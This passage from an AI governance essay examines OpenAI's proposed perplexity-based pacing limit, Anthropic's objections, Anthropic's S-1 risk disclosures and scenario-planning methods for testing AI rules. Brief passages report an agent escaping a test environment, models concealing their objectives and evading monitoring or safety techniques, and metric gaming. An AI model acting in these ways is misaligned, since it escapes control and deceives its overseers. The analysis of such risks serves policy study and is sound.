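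Downes (2026) has noticed that the proposal in OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future* is mostly about how to get past each limit. The proposal contains no level at which developers would stop for good. But Downes's commentary, which has the same title, is too harsh in calling the post "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". A limit that will rise later still applies until then, and Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

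### A competitor disputes the yardstick

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's loss curve, but disputed the first assumption. Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code.

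According to Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's older models, reported in Ifeng's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

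Kaplan also argues that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training to make a model's loss look worse without making the model less capable. If the limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic says it has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. If so, the limit could increase the danger it was meant to control. Kaplan would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

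Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in which measure the industry adopts, but anyone can check this argument against OpenAI's models. Pachocki had also already listed progress outside pretraining as a weakness of the idea. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure the problem using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best open models (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov is not sure that the leading companies' private models behave similarly, but if they do, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

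Kaplan accepts much of the rest of the proposal. He writes that he is eager to collaborate on shared measures, and his three additions all concern the most advanced models. A competitor is a good source of objections to assumptions the two companies don't share, such as which number to use, but officials will need to ask someone else about those that both companies hold, including that developers should design the limits.

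After identifying the load-bearing assumptions, an official can finish Dewar's steps. One signpost for the first assumption would be a large gain in capability without a matching fall in loss. That had already happened with o1 and o3, so officials should not wait for further warning. A signpost for the fourth would be an open model that came close to the agreed limit. To shape events, governments could pay for a shared test text that companies never see in advance and give auditors access to training code. As a hedge, they could write a second limit based on what finished models can do, and require companies to report serious incidents involving any model, however low its score.

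### Vision assessment

Assumption-based planning needs a plan, and many corporate visions don't contain one. The Dutch political scientist John Grin and the German philosopher Armin Grunwald edited a book in 2000 on how to assess technological visions themselves. Grunwald later divided the work into three stages:

1. Analysis. Separate what the vision treats as fact from what it treats as desirable. Note who promotes it and who had no part in writing it.
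2. Evaluation. Sort the factual claims by how well present knowledge supports them, and compare the values with those of other groups.
3. Management. Put the sorted claims before officials and the people affected, together with rival visions.

Evaluation is the most useful stage for someone reading a forecast. Grunwald distinguishes established knowledge, estimates based on that knowledge, conditions the forecaster expects to stay the same, and unsupported assumptions. Pachocki's passage contains or implies all four. OpenAI has measured the past fall in its models' loss. The prediction that the loss will soon reach 0.7 is an estimate based on the recent trend. It holds only if money, chips and official permission remain available. Pachocki would keep a limit in place until, for example, researchers had developed a successor to monitoring models' written reasoning. Anyone who expects them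 to do so before companies lose patience is making an unsupported assumption.

An official who sorts the passage this way can accept the measurement without accepting the rest, which is harder when all four appear together in one confidently written paragraph.

Grin put more weight on bringing different groups together to argue about a vision while they could still change it. Barkett's study of the two hopeful essays shows why this might matter. Both essays present people living with disease, poverty or authoritarian rule in developing countries as the main beneficiaries of AI, but these people had no part in writing either. Barkett cites research suggesting that people outside the technical community, particularly in the global South, tend to care more about precaution, fair distribution and local control. An official could ask some of them what "better" means in Altman's claim that everyone's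 life can be better. However, organising a serious discussion with the people a text describes can take months, while sorting the text takes an afternoon.

### Causal layered analysis

The futures researcher Sohail Inayatullah published causal layered analysis in 1998. It works on assumptions that are too deep to appear as claims. The analyst reads the same text at four levels, going down from the surface:

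1. The litany: the headlines, trends and problems that everybody repeats.
2. Systemic causes: the economic, political and technical explanations for them.
3. Worldview: the beliefs that make those explanations seem natural.
4. Myth or metaphor: the story or image underneath, which people often feel more than they think.

The analyst then replaces the metaphor and works back up to see which problems and remedies change.

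In OpenAI's proposal, the litany is that AI is advancing quickly and people could lose control of it. The main systemic cause is competition, because a cautious company may fall behind. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. The worldview is that intelligence is a single quantity and that more of it is good as long as people stay in charge. The metaphor is a contest of wits between people and machines, and OpenAI comes close to stating it when it calls perplexity the nearest thing to a model's IQ.

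Suppose the analyst replaces the IQ test comparison with a comparison to medicine. Drug regulators ask what a medicine is for, who will take it, what else those people are taking and what the side effects are, and they keep collecting reports after approval. They don't rely on a single measure of strength. Regulators who took this approach to AI would want separate evidence for separate uses, such as tutoring children or screening tenants, and would treat a chatbot's effect on a lonely teenager as a central concern. But a medicine doesn't copy itself or hide what it is doing, so officials who thought only of medicines would be badly prepared for rogue AI agents.

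The method is good at producing alternatives, but it can't show that the original author held the belief the analyst found. Another reader might interpret the metaphor in OpenAI's proposal as a speed limit on a motorway, as Lorica's title and much of the press coverage did, and arrive at different remedies.

### Reading the filings

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must list the main risks to investors. In a 2011 article called "Promising Pessimism", the sociologist Richard Tutton examined such disclosures by biotechnology companies. He found that firms known for promising new medicines also had to describe, often at length, the futures in which those medicines failed. This suggests a simple procedure:

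1. Collect a company's filing and its public essays from roughly the same period.
2. List the future events in each, good and bad.
3. Mark those that appear in only one, and those that appear in both but with a different meaning.
4. Check whether anything that the company says "could" happen has already happened.

The last step detects cases where a company presents a risk as hypothetical when it knows the harm has already happened. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle a Securities and Exchange Commission charge that it had done this with the misuse of its users' data.

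Anthropic's registration statement, known as an S-1, became public on 26 October 2026. In it, 93 of the 335 pages are about risks (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). This part runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The length is weak evidence of candour, because companies add risks to protect themselves from lawsuits. The risk section from the quantum computing company Quantinuum was also long, at 50,400 words.

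The contents are more informative, especially beside Amodei's essays.

| Subject | Amodei's public essays | Anthropic's S-1, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI acting on its own | Agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months (2026) | AI could take harmful actions at scale without human intervention |
| Checking that models are safe | Outside evaluators should get the same kind of access as employees (2026) | Anthropic's ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline |
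| Government action | Needed to help slow development (2026) | A possible harm to the business |
| Concentration of power | Liberal democracy could prevail permanently (2024) | AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries |
| Competitors | Not mentioned (2024) | Among the risks to the business |

Tutton's contrast between hopeful publicity and gloomy disclosure fits the 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" quite well. It fits the company's recent writing much less well, because the pessimism in the filing was not secret. Amodei had warned of rogue agents in September, and in a January 2026 essay had written about AI helping a few people to seize power. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent.

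In September Amodei proposed outside evaluation as a way to make AI safer. In the S-1, Anthropic tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that misaligned models could undermine its safety research, much of which its models now carry out. If the company's staff are finding alignment harder to measure, outside evaluators with the same access may find it harder too. An official considering Amodei's plan should therefore treat the evaluators' ability to detect a deceptive model as an assumption that the plan depends on and that could be wrong.

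Anthropic also warns in the filing that the insurance industry as a whole may not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, a legislature whose liability rule relied on compulsory insurance to pay victims would need another source of money for the largest disasters.

Amodei's essay presents government action as part of the solution, while the S-1 lists "regulatory intervention" between safety incidents and reputational harm as something that could go wrong. An S-1 is about the value of shares, and a rule can protect the public and still reduce profits, so this difference isn't necessarily hypocrisy. But the focus on share value also means that harm to other people belongs in a filing only if it might hurt the company. A million biased hiring decisions, for example, would matter to investors if they led to lawsuits or lost customers. Companies also don't have to say how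 likely each risk is, so regulators can use a filing to find neglected risks but not to rank them.

### Whether analysts find the same assumptions

Different readers of OpenAI's idea largely found the same weaknesses, which suggests that these methods don't only reflect the person using them. Within two weeks of Pachocki's essay, Davidmanheim, Mowshowitz and Kaplan had each pointed out that a limit on pretraining leaves out later improvements, as Pachocki himself had. So had Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Kaplan also thought companies could manipulate their scores, as did Larsen and colleagues, who give the example of a capable model that never writes the letter Z. The first Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite.

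Larsen and colleagues, and Zach Stein-Perlman in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, also warned that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. Progress could then jump if a company broke the agreement or a rival stole the research.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. None of these people was following Dewar's steps, several of them write for the same small community, and Stein-Perlman cites the same website on how to slow AI as Larsen and colleagues do. Their shared objections are about whether the limit would slow AI, and none concerns harm from systems too weak to reach the limit.

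Ecologists' method for estimating how many animals they haven't seen also works for estimating how many assumptions analysts have missed. Suppose two analysts read a vision separately. The first lists 8 assumptions and the second lists 6, with 4 on both lists. The second analyst found half of the first one's assumptions. If the second analyst's 6 are also about half of all the assumptions, there are about 12 in total. Together they have found 10, so about 2 are still missing. The estimate is too low if both analysts tend to notice the same things, which is a good reason to choose people who disagree about AI.

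Analysts bring assumptions of their own. Pachocki worried that perplexity is detached from practical tests of danger, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues set both worries aside because they think it is clearly right to slow AI down now. Someone who doubts that would give both problems much more weight. Even when the categories are fixed, analysts judge differently, as the two readers did in Birhane and colleagues' study of regulatory capture.

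An analyst can't avoid being influenced by their own opinion of AI companies, but can make the reasoning easy to check. OpenAI, Anthropic or a sceptical official could use data to examine the claim "If capability rises while perplexity stays the same, the limit won't slow AI much", but would find it hard to test "OpenAI assumes that intelligence is a contest". For each assumption that survives this check, scenario planners can then write a scenario in which it turns out to be false.

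The methods also work on arguments made by the companies' critics. An official might decide to ignore developers' warnings about catastrophe because campaigners say the warnings distract from present harms. The official is then assuming that concern about one kind of risk reduces concern about the other. This assumption is load-bearing, because without it the official has no reason to ignore the warnings. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that it is also vulnerable.

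## Testing rules against several futures

Once an official has found an assumption that a company's vision depends on, they can ask how a proposed rule would perform if that assumption were false. The best-known method for answering this question is scenario planning, whose most famous early user was an oil company. Planners write several scenarios, or stories about how the future might turn out, so that nobody mistakes one for a prediction.

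### Shell and the official future

Until the early 1970s, Royal Dutch/Shell planned from forecasts. Pierre Wack, who led the company's change of method, argues in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. They assume tomorrow will be much like today, so they fail when a big change is coming and people need them most.

Wack's first attempt, at Shell's French company, produced four scenarios from two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would keep or liberalise its restrictive oil policy. Managers learned little from them because each scenario had an obvious strategy, and the strategies conflicted.

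The planners then looked for developments that were already certain. Wack compares this to seeing heavy rain on the upper Ganges and knowing that a flood will reach the cities downstream within days. The planners found that no oil-exporting country had both large reserves and a pressing need to spend the income. The countries with the most oil therefore had little reason to pump as much as Shell's plans required. A sharp price rise was coming, though the planners didn't know when.

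Shell's managers still expected steady growth, so the planners described what it would require and called this the "three-miracles" scenario. Companies would have to make large discoveries in every oil region at once, exporters would have to use up their reserves for money they couldn't spend, and there could be no wars or accidents.

Peter Schwartz, who later ran scenario planning at Shell, popularised the term "official future" for this kind of shared expectation in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). The book draws on exercises with the White House and the US Environmental Protection Agency as well as with companies. Wack thought planners should include the official future among their scenarios, although it rarely comes true, because managers who don't recognise any of the futures tend to reject them all. He recommended using three scenarios, and four at most, according to *A perceptive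 and persistent pioneer* (2001).

By Wack's account, no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres were acting on the scenarios when the oil shock came in October 1973. Shell had also warned the governments of the main oil-importing countries, and its planners concluded that those governments would respond only after the event. The warning was accurate, and officials made too little of it. But Shell had its own interests in describing the future. OPEC and the Club of Rome, a group that warned of limits to growth, were both presenting oil as a limited resource, and historical research suggests that Shell used scenarios to counter them with a picture of innovation and plenty.

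### Three rules and four futures

Scenario planning offers no systematic way to compare policies. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes made this criticism in a 2003 study for RAND, and proposed comparing policies by their regret. Regret is the difference between how a policy turns out and how the best available policy would have turned out in the same future. If L(r, f) is the loss from rule r in future f, then:

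regret(r, f) = L(r, f) − the smallest loss from any rule in f

In an invented example, a legislature can adopt one of two AI rules or do nothing for now. Rule A puts strict duties on the few developers with the largest models. Rule B puts lighter duties on many more developers and on businesses that use AI. The losses are in billions of dollars and include the harm from AI and the cost of the rule. The regrets are in brackets.

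| Future | Rule A | Rule B | C: wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official future: the danger comes from a few huge models | 1 (0) | 3 (2) | 5 (4) |
| Cheap models that anyone can run become dangerous | 9 (5) | 4 (0) | 5 (1) |
| Harm builds up slowly through hiring and tenant screening | 8 (4) | 4 (0) | 6 (2) |
| AI progress stalls | 7 (4) | 4 (1) | 3 (0) |
| Largest regret | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Rule A does best in the official future. In the other three, it does worse than waiting, because officials and companies spend money on the wrong problem while everyone assumes the law has dealt with AI.

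An option's regret in each future is its loss minus the smallest loss in that row. If cheap models become dangerous, the smallest loss is 4, from rule B. Rule A's loss is 9, so its regret is 5, and the loss from waiting is 5, so waiting has a regret of 1. The most robust choice by this test is the one whose largest regret, read down its column, is smallest. That is rule B, with a largest regret of 2, although it is the best rule in only two of the four futures.

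A legislator who is confident in the official future may still prefer rule A. Suppose that future has probability p and the other three share the rest equally. Rule A loses 1 in the official future and an average of 8 in the others, while rule B loses 3 and an average of 4. Their expected losses are:

A: p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 7p

B: 3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − p

Rule A has a lower expected loss than rule B only if 8 − 7p is less than 4 − p, which means that p must be more than two-thirds. If the other futures are equally likely, waiting has a higher expected loss than rule B at any value of p. If they are not, waiting could have a lower expected loss than rule B, but only if AI progress were more than 50 per cent likely to stall.

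The legislators can choose between A and B without agreeing on the exact probability of the official future, as long as they agree on whether it is above two-thirds. A developer might put it at 90 per cent and a civil rights group at 30 per cent, and neither is likely to persuade the other. RAND's researchers recommend asking how far the probabilities would have to shift to change the decision. They point out that people with a stake in a policy tend to choose probabilities that support it.

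However, choosing the rule whose largest regret is smallest has a serious weakness, because adding one unlikely future can change the choice. Suppose a lobbyist proposes a fifth future, in which a very powerful system escapes because inspectors were busy with small firms. Rule A loses 2 in this future, rule B loses 10 and waiting loses 8. Rule B's largest regret is now 8, so rule A, whose largest regret is still 5, becomes the most robust choice. This happens even if the fifth future has only one chance in a thousand of occurring and so barely changes the expected losses. RAND's study acknowledges that this test can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters and is open to manipulation. Its researchers prefer to look for a policy with small regret across a wide range of futures, and to describe the futures in which that policy would fail.

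### Thousands of futures

Any choice of three or four scenarios is somewhat arbitrary. The RAND study adds that people are more drawn to stories about one dramatic event than to stories of gradual change, so a workshop may overlook problems that build up slowly. For example, a group writing AI scenarios could easily include an engineered pandemic and leave out a decade of biased tenant screening.

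Robust decision making, which Lempert and others developed at RAND, builds on assumption-based planning but uses computers to examine many more futures. Analysts begin with a proposed policy instead of a forecast. They run a model thousands of times with different assumptions, then use the computer to help find the conditions common to the futures where the policy fails. Then they revise the policy and test it again.

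In an early application, Lempert's team compared carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, such as how quickly businesses learn about new equipment from one another. They generated 1,611 futures, all consistent with the economic history of 1950 to 2000. A tax combined with subsidies did better than a tax alone unless climate damage was low or new technology spread easily. While the researchers wrote up their results, a computer kept searching for a plausible future that would contradict those results, and found none.

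*Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to water planning and climate policy. In the Colorado River basin, the method helped states and water users with competing interests agree on which conditions would leave them short of water.

AI rules are harder to test this way. Engineers can calculate how much water a reservoir will hold after a dry decade, but nobody has a comparable model of how an audit requirement affects the chance that an AI system escapes. The losses in a table like the one above would be guesses. Supporters of the method can reply that the model only has to show what follows from different assumptions. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warns that pursuing predictions can itself be counterproductive, or even dangerous. Still, thousands of runs of a model built on guesses could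 make officials overconfident.

### Who decides what is plausible

The fifth future in the example changed the result because someone was allowed to add it. Schwartz learned how much scenarios depend on who writes them while at the consultancy Global Business Network. Two weeks before the peso collapsed, the firm produced three scenarios for Mexico: "a good scenario, a better scenario, and a best scenario". In *Scenario Planning for the Long-term*, Schwartz blames this on a group of like-minded people talking only to one another.

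Anticipatory governance tries to bring more people into such discussions. In *Understanding ‘anticipatory governance’* (2013), the political scientist David Guston describes it as a society-wide capacity to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". It has three parts: foresight, engagement with the public, and integration, which brings social questions into the laboratory while scientists are still making choices.

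Guston directed a centre at Arizona State University that tried this with nanotechnology. The 2003 nanotechnology Act gave the centre its mandate, and one of its projects, NanoFutures, produced short descriptions of imaginary products. Selin explains in *Negotiating Plausibility* how the team chose which to use. They took ideas from scientific papers, popular science and science fiction, and wrote ten descriptions. Scientists at the university then checked whether each product could work, and colleagues at Georgia Tech searched thousands of publications for related research.

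The team dropped one product, a tattoo of magnetic ink that the wearer could rearrange with small magnets, after an engineer showed with equations that the magnets would pull the ink out of the skin. The engineer suggested a removable tattoo instead. In another description, a single brain chip became a network of chips because nobody knows exactly where memory is located. These are good reasons for changing a scenario because other experts can check them.

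But mass mailings failed to recruit enough scientists, and most of those who took part already knew the centre or had worked on science policy. They also judged the products before the public could comment. Selin defends this order because critics could otherwise dismiss a discussion of ethics by calling the technology impossible. She admits that the choice of products steers the conversation, and that starting with products encourages people to think as consumers.

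In March 2008 the same centre held the National Citizens' Technology Forum, in which 74 people at six sites across the United States discussed using nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities. The organisers gave them background material, access to experts and a professional facilitator. The panels' recommendations included better public information, effective regulation, and priority for treating illness over enhancing healthy people. Officials had no duty to respond, and no federal rule is known to have changed as a result.

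If an AI exercise copied the NanoFutures procedure, developers could check the technical side of each scenario, provided they gave reasons that outsiders could examine, as the engineer did. Developers should not be able to veto a scenario because they doubt that employers would misuse a model or that voters would turn against AI.

### Governments' scenarios for AI

Britain's Government Office for Science published five AI scenarios for 2030 in October 2023, just before the Bletchley Park summit. They differed in how capable and safe AI had become, who controlled it, how widely people used it and how far countries cooperated. In one, powerful open models caused accidents and misuse. In another, companies automated so many jobs that the public turned against AI. In a third, called "AI Disappoints", progress fell well short of expectations. Including that scenario suggests that officials had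 not simply adopted the future developers were promoting. It was a reasonable way to test policies that depended on rapid progress, although three years later it looks the least accurate of the five.

An expert group on AI futures at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published ten priority risks in November 2024. The group included people from companies, universities and governments, and an IBM researcher was one of its leaders. It still listed the concentration of power in a few companies or countries, which is among the least covered risks in the MIT map of AI governance documents.

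In February 2026 the OECD published four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates by 2030. These are easier to compare with evidence than the British ones, but they differ from one another mainly in how capable AI becomes. An official who tested the invented rule A against them would probably find that it wastes money if progress stalls, but could easily miss that it fails in the two futures where cheap models or slow harms are the problem.

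Other exercises have rehearsed the response to a crisis. In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran two for AI security incidents, one at a Microsoft office and one at the headquarters of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to developers. In 2025 RAND published the results of games in which current and former officials and other experts played the president's senior security advisers. In one game, AI agents carried out cyberattacks and the players had to respond before they knew who or what was responsible. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 made that scenario look much less speculative.

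| Exercise | Who took part | Developers' influence on the assumptions | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK scenarios, 2023 | Officials, with outside experts, including from industry | Some, through advice and published research; officials wrote the scenarios | No known change to a rule |
| OECD risk list, 2024 | Experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society | Company staff were members | Advice to governments |
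| CISA exercises, 2024 | About 150 specialists from government, industry and abroad | Substantial; companies took part and hosted | A voluntary guide to sharing information, January 2025 |
| RAND crisis games, 2025 | Current and former officials, and other experts | Limited; RAND wrote the scenarios | Recommendations, but no known change to a rule |
| OECD scenarios, 2026 | OECD staff, drawing on research and expert opinion | Indirect, through evidence about their models | No known change to a rule |

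The CISA exercises had the clearest practical result, a voluntary guide. Britain's scenarios came out in the same autumn as its AI Safety Institute, but the institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers had announced months earlier. The government that took office in 2024 promised a law on the most powerful models but had not introduced one by the end of 2025. Exercises can also influence officials without changing a statute, so the last column may understate their effects.

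### Whether decisions improve

Most of the evidence for Shell, the usual success story, comes from people who worked on its scenarios. An article in strategy+business about Wack's legacy reports that most companies that write scenarios struggle to base real decisions on them.

Experiments give modest support for this approach. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found in 2013 that management students who went through a full scenario exercise were less influenced by how a problem was worded. In 2015 Shardul Phadnis and colleagues reported that experts who plan freight transport tended to favour investments that would do well in a scenario they had just studied, but leaned towards more adaptable investments after working through several scenarios. Neither study lasted long enough to show whether participants' decisions turned out better. Supporters of robust decision making also acknowledge that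 there are few evaluations of their method.

The freight study also suggests why a single vivid future can be a poor guide even for specialists. The most influential AI scenario of 2025 was probably "AI 2027", a detailed story with two endings, written by a team whose leader had worked at OpenAI. Vice President Vance said he had read it. The official scenarios from Britain and the OECD received much less publicity.

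The computer methods are hard to adopt because a good model of a complicated system takes a lot of time and money to build. Ordinary scenarios are cheaper, and Ramirez, Lang and colleagues describe ways to produce them faster and with fewer resources in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*. In *What If?*, a guide from Schwartz's consultancy, Scearce and Fulton (2004) describe how a network of American charitable funders did a useful exercise in three hours in 2003. However, the organisers had prepared the scenarios in advance, so the participants had little say in which futures they discussed.

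Companies that want to delay a rule could ask for one more round of scenarios. A legislature can limit this by setting the deadline and the number of futures before the work starts. A short exercise also doesn't have to slow a legislature much. California took 23 months to get from SB 1047 to a law in force, and two months of testing would have added less than a tenth to that time.

Capture is harder to prevent. Developers have staff who can attend every workshop, while a tenants' group may have to take time away from its clients to attend. Paying such groups to take part would help, as would publishing who proposed each future, who wanted it removed and why. Without such a record, an exercise could make a company's official future look as if it had passed a fair test.

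Officials may also spread their attention over futures that never arrive, which would raise the effective number of futures without making anyone safer. Selin acknowledges the danger Nordmann described, that such futures can distract people from present problems. RAND's researchers would still rather include some implausible futures at first, because analysts can remove them later but can't test a rule against a future nobody thought of.

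Considering a possible future takes far less work than preparing for it. An official can use an unlikely scenario to find a weakness in a rule, then choose a signpost, meaning a development that would justify more work. If the signpost is that an open model catches up with the leading ones, someone has to test open models every few months and have the authority to reopen the rule.
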